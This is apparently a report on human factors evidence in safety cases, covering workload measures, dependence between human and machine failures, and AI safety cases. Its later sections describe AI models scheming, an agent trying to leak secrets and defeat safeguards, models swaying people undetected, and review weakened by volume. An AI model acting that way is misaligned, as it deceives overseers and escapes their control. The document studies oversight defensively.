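An average workload score can hide an overloaded person. If nine controllers score 45 and one scores 95, the average is only 50. The overloaded controller may be the least experienced, or the only one working the busiest sector. A claim about overload should therefore be based on the highest scores and the busiest minutes. As in device tests, the participants also have to resemble the people who will do the job.

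Practice can distort a comparison in either direction. Controllers who work the same traffic first without a tool and then with it may do better the second time because they remember the traffic. Half of them should start with the tool, and the traffic should differ enough between runs that nobody can recognise it. But a good tool may look bad on the first day because controllers aren't used to it. Practice can also affect SAGAT scores, because after two or three freezes participants can guess the next questions and start memorising the answers.

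Finally, most trials contain few or none of the events that matter most. A test team can stage failures, but participants who have already seen two that morning will expect a third.

### The dispute over folk models

Some critics think the concepts themselves are the problem. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors specialists often treat everyday ideas as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency about automation. They argued that these "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things people can measure. They added that folk models can't be disproved and that specialists easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to explain.

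The circularity is easiest to see in an accident report. Suppose a pilot flies into a mountain, and the investigators conclude that he lost situation awareness. If they infer this from the crash alone, it doesn't explain the crash, and no other evidence about the flight could have counted against it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust are "viable" scientific concepts supported by many experiments. Researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiological signs and self-reports, and can build computer models of it. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. A controller may understand the traffic perfectly and still choose a bad solution, or be unaware of a conflict that resolves itself. If awareness and performance can differ in this way, a low SAGAT score before the event is separate evidence rather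 than a restatement of the outcome.

The defenders seem right that claims about these concepts can be disproved. The prediction that better awareness leads to better performance can fail, and the meta-analyses show that it often does, at least in its strong form. Those failures are a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores. The critics also have a point about definitions. Matthews and colleagues note that the two most cited works on workload define it differently. Hart and Staveland treat it as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance, while the other work treats it as the balance between the mental resources a task needs and those a person has.

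De Winter, one of Matthews's co-authors, has proposed that we stop asking whether workload exists. On this view, a NASA-TLX score is just the result of filling in the form and calculating the total, and it is worth having if it predicts something useful. Dekker has called this an ethical cop-out. But the approach is sensible for a safety case, because safety case writers then have to show what the score predicts in their own setting instead of relying on the name of the scale.

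Hollnagel and Dekker make a broader objection in a more recent paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2024). They blame many of the field's difficulties on a widely shared view of people as components of a system. Giving an operator a failure rate in a safety case, as one would a valve, reflects that view. People also adapt, help each other and work around bad equipment, and a failure rate from a fixed test doesn't measure this. But, as at the LPG depot, leaving out the estimate would only hide the assumption that the operator is reliable enough.

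### Matching the score to the claim

A score can be good evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for an ambitious one, so safety case writers should choose the claim first.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff showed no obvious overload in the tested conditions | Short ratings during the task, NASA-TLX, a secondary task | The test includes the busiest realistic traffic, and the team reports the highest scores and any missing answers |
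| Design B is better than design A | NASA-TLX for workload, SAGAT for awareness, d′ for the use of advice | The same or similar people use both designs, in balanced order, with a difference too large to be chance |
| Staff fail to catch an error less than once in a stated number of cases | Counts of observed failures on the critical task | The test has enough independent trials, realistic surprise and participants who resemble the real staff |

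The scores have their best record in comparing designs. Parasuraman and his co-authors gave examples of workload measurements that improved the design of aircraft. A comparison needs no absolute pass mark. If pilots find the same approach much less demanding with one display, the manufacturer has a reason to choose that display even if nobody can say what a score of 48 means. That reason is weaker if pilots make more errors with one display than the other, and the errors should then decide the choice.

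Overload ratings are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If three of ten controllers press "overloaded" during ordinary traffic, the project has a problem, whether or not workload is a valid scientific construct. If none do, the project can claim an absence of overload only for the traffic, people and equipment it tested.

Questionnaires cannot provide a failure rate. A trust rating of 5.5 cannot be converted into a probability that a controller will catch a wrong prediction, and neither can a SAGAT score of 78%. Even direct counts give only rough estimates. Group A missed four of 40 errors, or 10%, but by the arithmetic used earlier for medical devices, its true rate could be as high as about 21%. This estimate would be even less certain if two inattentive controllers accounted for all four misses, because the 40 trials would then not be independent.

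## Should the argument about people be separate from the safety case?

A project can put its argument about people in a separate document, in a marked module of the safety case, or wherever the safety case relies on a person. In the third arrangement, the claim that a crew will start a backup pump goes in the chapter on cooling, and the claim that a technician will remove a bypass goes in the chapter on overfilling. Each regime described so far is closest to one of these three arrangements, though not all of them fit neatly.

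| Arrangement | Regimes closest to it | Link to the rest of the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Separate document | Eurocontrol's Human Factors Case, SESAR's assessment report, the human factors integration case in British defence, the FDA's human factors report | Usually depends on someone passing on the findings |
| Module | The human factors chapter of an American nuclear application | The accident analysis and risk assessment supply the list of important human actions |
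| Claims throughout | British nuclear power, offshore installations, COMAH sites | Each human claim supports the argument about a particular hazard |

ONR's *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023), a guide for inspectors, lets British nuclear companies write stand-alone human factors documents or put the evidence in their engineering and safety documents. Either way, the amount of evidence should match the importance, novelty and complexity of what people have to do.

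### The case for a separate document

A manager will notice if a separate human factors report is missing, but may not notice that none of 40 chapters on equipment mentions the operator. Schedl and Fritz (2012), in *The Role of Human Factors in System Safety Analyses*, complain that many safety analyses cover only the equipment, and that even IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, hardly deals with people. They suggest that one reason is that most of the analysts' tools work only for hardware.

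A separate case also gives human factors work an owner and a budget. Mellett and Nendick found that project managers had trouble justifying money for human factors because nobody had clearly defined the benefit, and they offered the Human Factors Case partly as a way to justify the spending. But a voluntary document is easy to cut. EUROCONTROL/FAA's *A Human Performance Standard of Excellence* (2015), from the group behind the 2010 white paper, reported that air traffic companies had made little noticeable use of the group's advice, and noted that safety is mandatory in air traffic management but human performance is not.

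Some important questions about people have little to do with safety. A control centre needs to know whether retraining for a new tool will be too expensive, whether the centre will have to recruit a different kind of person, and whether controllers will want to use the tool. The 2015 standard covers 12 subjects, including staff health, selection and leadership. Most of this material would make a safety case longer without making it more convincing. The Maastricht centre's wish to keep creative work away from mandatory rules is a similar argument for separation.

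Specialist review is a weaker reason for separation, because specialists can review material inside a larger document. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain, its human factors assessor examined the relevant claims, arguments and evidence within the general safety report. ONR does expect human factors specialists to write and review any stand-alone document, whereas someone from another discipline may write up a simple analysis if a specialist checks it.

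### The case against it

In 2010, EUROCONTROL and the FAA argued that every stage of the safety assessment should cover human performance. Specialists would analyse tasks when the team models the system, predict errors when it looks for hazards, and monitor performance once the system is in service. HSE similarly wants offshore companies to integrate human factors throughout their safety management. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety*, take the same view of defence systems. They describe a draft international standard, IEC 63187, and argue that designers should treat people as part of the system's architecture, not just as possible causes of failure.

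#### Conflicting assumptions

ONR inspectors have to watch for "silo working", in which specialists assess their subjects in parallel and produce arguments that don't fit together. For example, building engineers may choose a room's light level from general industry guidance, while a human factors analyst assumes that an operator can read a small gauge there. Each document may look correct to its reviewer even though the operator can't read the gauge.

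#### Late delivery

At Maastricht, a full safety case began with the project, and only the separate Human Factors Case came late, Mellett and Nendick report.

In *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems*, Daouk (2002) argues, using the example of a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft, that designers who consider people only after settling the automation can change little except the screens and the training. She also criticizes safety assessments done after the design, because analysts too often adjust their model until it gives the answer they want. Merging the argument about people with the safety case therefore won't help if both are written after the design is settled.

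#### Claims that nobody owns

A safety analyst may claim that the operator will respond within ten minutes and assume that the human factors team will find the evidence. ONR wants companies to check whether such claims are achievable, and its inspectors look for examples of human factors work changing a claim.

On a large project, different teams and suppliers may keep their own registers of issues and assumptions. The guide warns against letting project managers close these issues alone, because they may miss the effect on safety. A company that closes an issue without fully resolving it has to record the remaining weakness in the safety case.

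#### Paperwork that satisfies the assessor

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as a formality.

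Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. He thought that they were too long, that companies too often paid outsiders to write them, and that they lacked input from the people who operated the equipment. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house.

His criticisms could support either side, though he wasn't discussing separate human factors documents. Another file would give a busy assessor more paper, which they might accept without reading. But a short file written with the operators could supply the input he found missing. The Nimrod safety case also shows that putting everything in one place doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about it.

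### Problems with full integration

If claims about people are spread through the whole safety case, the total workload may be missed. Suppose a plant loses part of its power supply. The only operator on duty has four minutes of work in the cooling chapter, five in the ventilation chapter and six in the fire chapter. Each author checks that the task fits into the ten minutes available. Together the tasks take 15 minutes, but no chapter includes that total, and a module on people is the natural place for it.

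Integration can also reduce the specialists' influence on the design. ONR warns that they will probably have little if they all work in the safety case team, so it usually wants some in the engineering team as well. NATS, whose human factors group belonged to the safety division, dealt with this by also giving large projects their own human factors leads. According to Mellett and Nendick, the leads entered their requirements and risks in the projects' databases.

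No well-known study compares the three arrangements by outcome, and neither ONR nor EUROCONTROL/FAA cites one. The Heathrow tower move went well, but NATS combined a dedicated process on human error with a full safety case, so its success doesn't favour either side. Accidents are too rare for a direct comparison. Researchers could take finished safety cases of each kind and count the claims about people that have no evidence or contradict another document. This would test the main complaints about each arrangement, but it wouldn't show which one saves lives.

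Without such a study, it seems most sensible to divide the material by subject. Recruitment costs and job satisfaction can go in a separate document, but any human action that the safety argument depends on should be in the safety case. The main technical reason is that human and machine failures are often connected.

### Why two safeguards can fail together

Suppose a conflict-detection tool misses one in 1,000 pairs of aircraft that are on course to come too close. In a simulation without the tool, controllers miss one in 100. The engineers report the first figure in one file, and the human factors team reports the second in another. A safety analyst multiplies them and concludes that the tool and the controllers will both miss only one conflict in 100,000.

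The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which means that controllers are no more likely than usual to miss a conflict when the tool has missed it. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- **Shared information.** If the radar loses an aircraft, neither the tool nor the controller can see it.
- **Shared difficulty.** An unusual manoeuvre may be hard for both to predict.
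- **Reliance.** A controller who trusts the tool may look for conflicts less carefully than one who works without it.
- **A single cause.** If a controller forgets to enter an instruction in the computer, the tool may miss a conflict, and the person who has to catch it is the one who has just forgotten something.

The controllers' overall error rate doesn't show how often they miss the same conflicts as the tool. In 100,000 conflicts, the tool misses 100 and controllers without the tool miss 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one conflict gets past both. But if the tool's 100 misses include the hardest cases, controllers might miss 50 of those and 950 of the other 99,900. Fifty conflicts would then get past both, and the controllers' overall error rate would still be one in 100.

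#### The THERP formulas

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann dealt with dependence in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst starts with *p*, the probability that a person fails at a task considered alone, then judges how strongly that task depends on an earlier one that has failed, and picks one of five formulas accordingly. In the first four columns below, the formulas are applied to the conflict tool, with *p* = 0.01.

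| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the controller misses a conflict the tool has missed | Both miss it | Catches in a row needed to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 299 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 17,000 | 49 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 6,600 | 19 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | None |

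Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average. With low dependence, the second failure is certain in one of every 20 cases and has its usual probability in the other 19. With high dependence, it is certain in half the cases. For the conflict tool, the second failure then has a probability of (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. The chance that both miss a conflict is 0.001 × 0.505, or about one in 2,000, which is 50 times the analyst's figure.

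Training that cut the controllers' own error rate tenfold, to one in 1,000, would hardly help, because under high dependence the chance of a joint miss would still be about one in 2,000. Reducing the dependence from high to low would make a joint miss more than eight times less likely. One way to do this might be to have a second controller search the radar picture without seeing the tool's list.

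The formulas are only a rough guide. Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by judgement and were concerned with dependence between human actions, such as two people checking the same valve. Applying the formulas to a machine and a person goes beyond that purpose, but it is still useful for seeing how much a safety argument depends on assuming independence.

A direct test is better. The project can stage conflicts that the tool misses and count how many the controllers catch. The last column of the table shows how many they must catch in a row, in independent trials, to support each rate with 95% confidence. Five catches out of five would support a rate better than high dependence, but supporting independence would take about 300 catches in a row. As with other staged tests, the controllers may perform worse in real operations.

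ONR expects an assessment of dependence whenever a safety case relies on more than one operator action after a fault. EUROCONTROL/FAA place this assessment at the stage where analysts combine separate hazards into one risk model. Both require someone to look at the failures together, which is difficult if each team sees only its own file.

### How modules can state what they need from each other

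In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), Tim Kelly of the University of York described how to divide a safety case into modules without losing the connections between them. Each module lists the claims it offers to other modules, the claims it relies on from them, and the conditions under which its argument holds. A "contract" records how a claim in one module supports the argument in another.

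An agreement for the conflict tool could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Term | Tool module | Controller module |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | The tool lists at least 999 of every 1,000 conflicts. It marks any aircraft that leaves its predicted path within ten seconds. | Controllers catch at least 94 of every 100 conflicts that the tool misses, in time to separate the aircraft. They enter at least 99% of instructions within 15 seconds. |
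| Assumptions | Controllers enter instructions at the guaranteed rate. Traffic stays within the tested range. | The tool marks aircraft as guaranteed. The radar picture is always visible. No controller handles more than 15 aircraft at once. |
| Evidence | Tests on recorded traffic with known conflicts | At least 49 staged misses, all caught, by controllers with months of experience of the tool, and computer records of entry times |
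| The guarantee lapses if | The software or its data sources change | The tool, staffing, training or screen layout changes |

The main safety case combines the two guarantees. The tool misses at most one conflict in 1,000, and controllers miss at most 6% of those, so both miss at most six in 100,000, or about one in 17,000. The control centre's safety manager owns this claim, because neither module can prove it alone. The controllers' general error rate of one in 100 doesn't appear anywhere, because it doesn't measure how often they miss the conflicts that the tool has missed. If the centre needs at most one in 100,000, the agreement shows that it needs another safeguard.

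The last row matters most when something improves. Suppose a new version of the tool misses only one conflict in 2,000, but controllers come to rely on it and now miss 15% of the conflicts it misses. Both then fail in 7.5 of every 100,000 conflicts, which is worse than before, though the engineers would naturally report the new version as a safety gain. Under the agreement, the controllers' guarantee lapses with the new version, so the centre has to repeat the test before claiming any gain.

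The two modules also rely on each other. The tool's accuracy depends on controllers entering their instructions, and the controllers' guarantee depends on the tool marking aircraft correctly. If each team only cites the other's guarantee, the argument is circular. The staged misses should therefore use the real tool and real controllers together, and include some misses caused by an instruction that a controller forgot to enter.

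An agreement covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down, and these can go out of date. Daouk wrote that few authors recognised how important it was to record assumptions so that people could change a design safely later. Nuclear sites in Britain review their safety cases periodically, and ONR suggests checking then whether the plant now relies more on its operators and whether the evidence still matches current staffing, training and procedures. The control centre could use a similar review to check its agreement against how controllers now work with the tool.

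## What do AI safety cases say about users and operators?

Published safety cases for the most capable AI models concentrate on what a model could do, and rarely cover honest users who accept a wrong answer. The people they describe are usually either attackers who want the model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or employees of the developer who check the model's output for anything harmful.

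### The first proposals and the UK AI Security Institute

Two proposals from 2024 shaped much of the later work. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer and three co-authors, sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The paper defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, covers a wider range of dangers. Feakins and colleagues point out that some definitions leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological harm a model might do by telling users what they want to hear.

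The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began researching safety cases in 2024 and built on this framework. In one of its safety case templates, the developer argues that a model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack. People have a larger role in a second template, written with the research group Redwood Research. It covers an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secrets. The developer argues that its safeguards would work even if the agent tried to defeat them.

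*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists the people and systems in that second case. A human auditor inspects the agent's work and decides whether it breaks company policy. The auditor, like the automated monitors, is tested at regular intervals, for example with staged attacks. These tests would give the safety case direct evidence about a critical task, much like the staged misses for the conflict tool. The list has no similar test for the user, a company developer who asks the agent for help and may be the first to see that something is wrong.

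*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the institute as saying that such cases "should make arguments about more than just the technical system". But Feakins and colleagues read a 2025 paper by Hilton and others at the institute as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable models. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments probably matter more for more capable models, because a powerful and opaque model needs a well-run organisation around it. The view they attribute to Hilton makes some sense if a model is so capable that even well-trained staff can't judge its work. But the company would still depend on staff to limit the model's access and to stop it.

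Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI developers write safety cases. They think developers mostly write them to show that tests of a finished model found nothing wrong, whereas engineers in other industries build the argument throughout a system's life. They list 13 documents from this field, none of them formally peer reviewed. Under their own approach, users join regulators and developers in deciding how much risk to tolerate, but this doesn't establish that users can use the model safely. Their worked example covers dangerous weapons knowledge and models that hide their aims, and includes little about what users or operators must be able to do.

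### York's BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, most of whose work is on safety-critical systems, wanted to connect arguments about a model with arguments about its use. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". One of the authors is Sujan, who also led the study of the autonomous insulin pump. Their safety case has four kinds of module:

| Module | Main claim | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
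| Ethics | The benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared | People can disagree with the AI, and explanations suit those who receive them |
| System | The whole system is safe enough throughout its life | People rely on the AI neither too much nor too little, and there are enough staff |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets its safety requirements | Its outputs can be explained |
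| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities don't lead to unacceptable outcomes | Mainly through misuse and the safeguards against it |

Suppose a ferry steers itself across a busy harbour while a supervisor watches from the shore. The claim that its camera software recognises small boats belongs in the module on the purpose-specific model, while the system module contains the claims that the supervisor will notice a boat the software misses and that one supervisor is enough for three ferries.

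The supervisor's freedom to overrule the software belongs under ethics, in a part on human autonomy. Habli and colleagues include autonomy because oversight is a weak safeguard if people can't act on their own judgement, and they mention workplaces where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI. A supervisor who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary stop may hesitate, however good the display is. The human factors methods described so far would detect this only if someone thought to ask about it.

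For explanations, the paper uses four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice: a helpful speaker says enough but not too much, tells the truth, stays on the subject and is clear. These maxims could become tests for a system's explanations. A warning that lists 40 sensor readings may be true and relevant, but it gives the supervisor too much to read in the few seconds before a collision.

The paper is much more specific about machines than about people. In one example, researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. It recommended a sudden large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the training, the figure fell to 8%. The paper gives no estimate of how often clinicians would notice and refuse the remaining bad recommendations, which matters just as much to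 the patient.

Another example is a satellite that detects wildfires. It must identify 95% of the fires it photographs and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. No requirement covers the people who receive the alerts, even though someone who has seen 50 false alarms may be slow to act on the next one.

Habli and colleagues focus on the structure of the argument and call for case studies on real systems. Their structure makes it harder to overlook users and operators, because a safety case without claims about reliance or staffing has a visible gap in the system module. But claims about the same supervisor are split between two modules, so someone has to check that they fit together. A developer that writes only the general-purpose module may make no claims about ordinary users.

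### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm this way when used inside the company. Six outside reviewers examined the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues). The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI.

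Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers trace every claim to its evidence and look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The aim is to reach a point where no credible doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

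#### How the argument depends on people

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It tested the model for these abilities and concluded that the model had neither.

The high bar for stealth comes from the claim that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, and the company supervises the AI at least as closely, only a very stealthy AI could succeed. But if reviewers miss more than DeepMind assumed, a less stealthy model could do harm, and a model's failure on a test of top human stealth would be less reassuring.

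Barrett and colleagues looked for the evidence behind this claim. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They thought the paper established none of the three things this comparison requires: that supervision has prevented severe harm by employees, that companies will supervise AI at least as closely as employees, and that the two are similar enough for the same supervision to work.

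#### The counter-case on human oversight

The reviewers' first objection was that DeepMind had not described oversight of the model. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how fast someone can intervene, or who can shut the model down. It also doesn't make clear who the users are, since "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

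They then gave two examples of ordinary controls failing, neither of which depended on anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

These accidents show that one bad change can get through and cause enormous damage. They are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because they don't show how often supervisors catch someone who is trying to do harm. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

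The remaining objections concern differences between AI and employees, commercial pressure to relax checks, and human limits such as automation bias, tiredness from too many alerts, and lack of time. The reviewers add that if AI helps write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is no longer independent.

Barrett and colleagues also cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of cases. This is one of the few measurements of people in the debate, but it is hard to interpret because, as they note elsewhere in the review, the result could reflect persuasive skill or time pressure on the participants rather than stealth.

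#### DeepMind's own caveats

DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses:

- A model may have skills, for example in coding, that go beyond what its reviewers can understand.
- It may act faster than people can respond.
- It may have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and so need less stealth.
- Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code.
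- Economic pressure may lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly.
- The human results used for comparison came from very few people and were noisy.

To illustrate the caveat about volume, suppose five engineers each spend eight hours a day reviewing code, and each change takes 16 minutes to check properly. They can check 150 changes a day. If an AI agent produces 600, they can either spend four minutes on each or check 150 properly and leave 450 unread. The company could still truthfully say that its engineers review AI-written code, although the review would be much weaker than before.

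DeepMind thought its argument would hold in the near future despite the caveats. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

#### What the reviewers wanted instead

Barrett and colleagues ask for evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in conditions like those of deployment, including against a model that tries to evade them. The developer should also show that its layers of oversight fail independently. Outside reviewers should be able to see typical logs, near misses and proof that the developer used the controls. If the developer relaxes the oversight described in a safety case, the case should no longer apply.

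The third counter-case extends this to the people who produce the evidence. Safety-critical industries require proof that staff in safety roles are competent, and the reviewers know of no comparable framework for people who evaluate AI models.

The review set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which is a good way to find weaknesses but not to judge how much they matter. Its writers had little access to DeepMind's internal information, and they didn't claim that severe harm would occur. They also held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a real deployment decision, though they didn't know whether DeepMind had used it for one. If the paper was only a research exercise, some of its gaps are more forgivable. The objection about oversight still stands, because the paper's conclusion depends on an untested claim about human reviewers.

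### How often do projects study the work around the AI?

One might expect safety cases for narrower systems to cover users and operators better, since their writers know where people will use the technology. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, checked this for 22 projects that a University of York programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three in shipping, and the rest ranged from aviation to fruit picking.

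By their count, only one project applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment and organisation around the AI. The ASSIST project adapted an AI platform, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, then organised what they learned with a model called SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety). The model has six elements, shown here with invented questions for an ambulance control room:

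| Element | Example question |
|---|---|
| People | Can a new call handler tell when the AI has misunderstood a caller? |
| Tasks | Does the AI's advice arrive while the handler is asking something urgent? |
| Tools and technology | Does the advice appear on the screen the handler is already using? |
| Organisation | Does a handler who ignores the AI have to justify it afterwards? |
| Physical environment | Can handlers hear an alert in a noisy room? |
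| External environment | Do national rules on emergency calls conflict with the AI's advice? |

The ASSIST team used the results to write recommendations for the whole service, not just the software. Preston and colleagues think other projects would have benefited from the same approach. The fruit-picking team, for example, wrote scenarios for its robot but didn't study how the robot would fit in with what was already happening on the farm.

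They also found that researchers used "human-centred" loosely. One team applied the term to software that predicts whether a distracted driver can take back control of a car. The team involved users in the evaluation, but the project was mainly about the algorithm and one interaction with it.

The figure of one in 22 may be slightly too low, because the insulin pump project, which studied the work around the pump, was also among the 22. Even if we count it, 20 projects did no such analysis. Some were about narrow technical problems, such as fire detection on a satellite, for which it would have been excessive. The projects are also not a random sample, and two of the three authors had worked on the insulin pump study. But all 22 were part of a programme devoted to assuring autonomous systems, so one would expect them to do more of this work than ordinary commercial projects.

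### Where does the system end?

A ferry company knows who supervises its ferry, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of deployers. A hospital might use the model to draft replies to patients, a bank might use it to check loan applications, and a software company might build it into a product for schools. The developer has to set a boundary for its safety case, and where it sets that boundary largely determines which people the case covers.

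| Boundary | People inside | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | None | Everyone who uses, supervises or reviews the model |
| The developer's company | Staff who use the model, auditors and security teams | Deployers, their staff and their customers |
| One deployer's service | Its users, operators and managers | How the developer built and tested the model, unless it shares the evidence |

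Mylius chose the second boundary for his analysis of the AI agent. His system is the whole AI company, with the user, the auditor and the developer's teams inside it and the internet outside. He used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how interactions between people, software and organisations can cause accidents even when no single part is broken.

This works well for an agent that only the company's staff use, because the company can test, train and question everyone involved. But all six losses that Mylius lists, such as stolen research, fines and damage to reputation, fall on the AI company. He notes that a full analysis might include other parties. If the company also sold the agent to hospitals, the analysis would need to cover harm to patients and how nurses could prevent it.

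Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain why the boundary is hard to draw. An organisation following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, determines its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer. A company like Google or Microsoft has several of these roles at once, and a customer that retrains a model on its own data for a new purpose becomes partly a producer. There is little guidance on drawing boundaries for products assembled from several companies' parts, and no standard way to list what each part depends on or who is responsible where the parts connect.

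The authors warn of blind spots at these points. Suppose the developer assumes that a doctor reads every drafted reply before it goes to a patient. The software supplier then adds a button that approves 20 drafts at once, and the hospital assumes that the supplier has tested it. Each organisation's documents may be accurate, but nobody has shown that doctors notice a dangerous sentence in a batch of 20. The NHS in England partly addresses this with separate safety cases for the manufacturer and the hospital, but those standards were written for products with a known medical purpose.

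Ziosi and colleagues classify the boundary problem as a mismatch with established risk management. They say that regulators, standards bodies, supply-chain experts, and developers at both ends of the chain should solve it. They propose no solution because their aim was to list open problems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides some of this responsibility, though it doesn't require a safety case. Its main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

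Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop it safely

The list has much in common with EASA's objectives for AI in aviation. It applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a spelling mistake in a medical device's menu needs less oversight than a wrong diagnosis.

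Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters here for the same reason autonomy matters in York's claim. A clerk who understands that an AI has wrongly rejected an applicant cannot protect the applicant if only a manager can reverse the decision.

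The Act also addresses one version of the boundary problem. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on those models. This information should help a hospital's supplier understand the model's limits, but it doesn't cover how doctors will behave.

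Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Once these rules apply, providers will have to document their oversight measures, but the Act sets no minimum for how often people must catch errors. Being "aware" of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a recruiter may learn about it in a training course and still accept the AI's ranking of 200 applicants after reading only the top ten applications.

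## How well do people use and supervise AI models?

People usually do better with an AI model's help than without it, but often worse than the model would do alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as studies appear, puts the benefit of AI help at 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help scores higher than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Results vary so much between studies that neither average predicts a particular case.

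An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together made worse decisions than the better of the two alone, but did better than either at creating content. Together they also outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered the score. The overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it isn't inevitable.

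Trials with doctors also show mixed results. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors using AI outperformed colleagues using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone (summarised in *AI Consilium*, 2026).

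A safety case that relies on a person as a safeguard instead needs a figure for how often that person reaches the right answer when the model is wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

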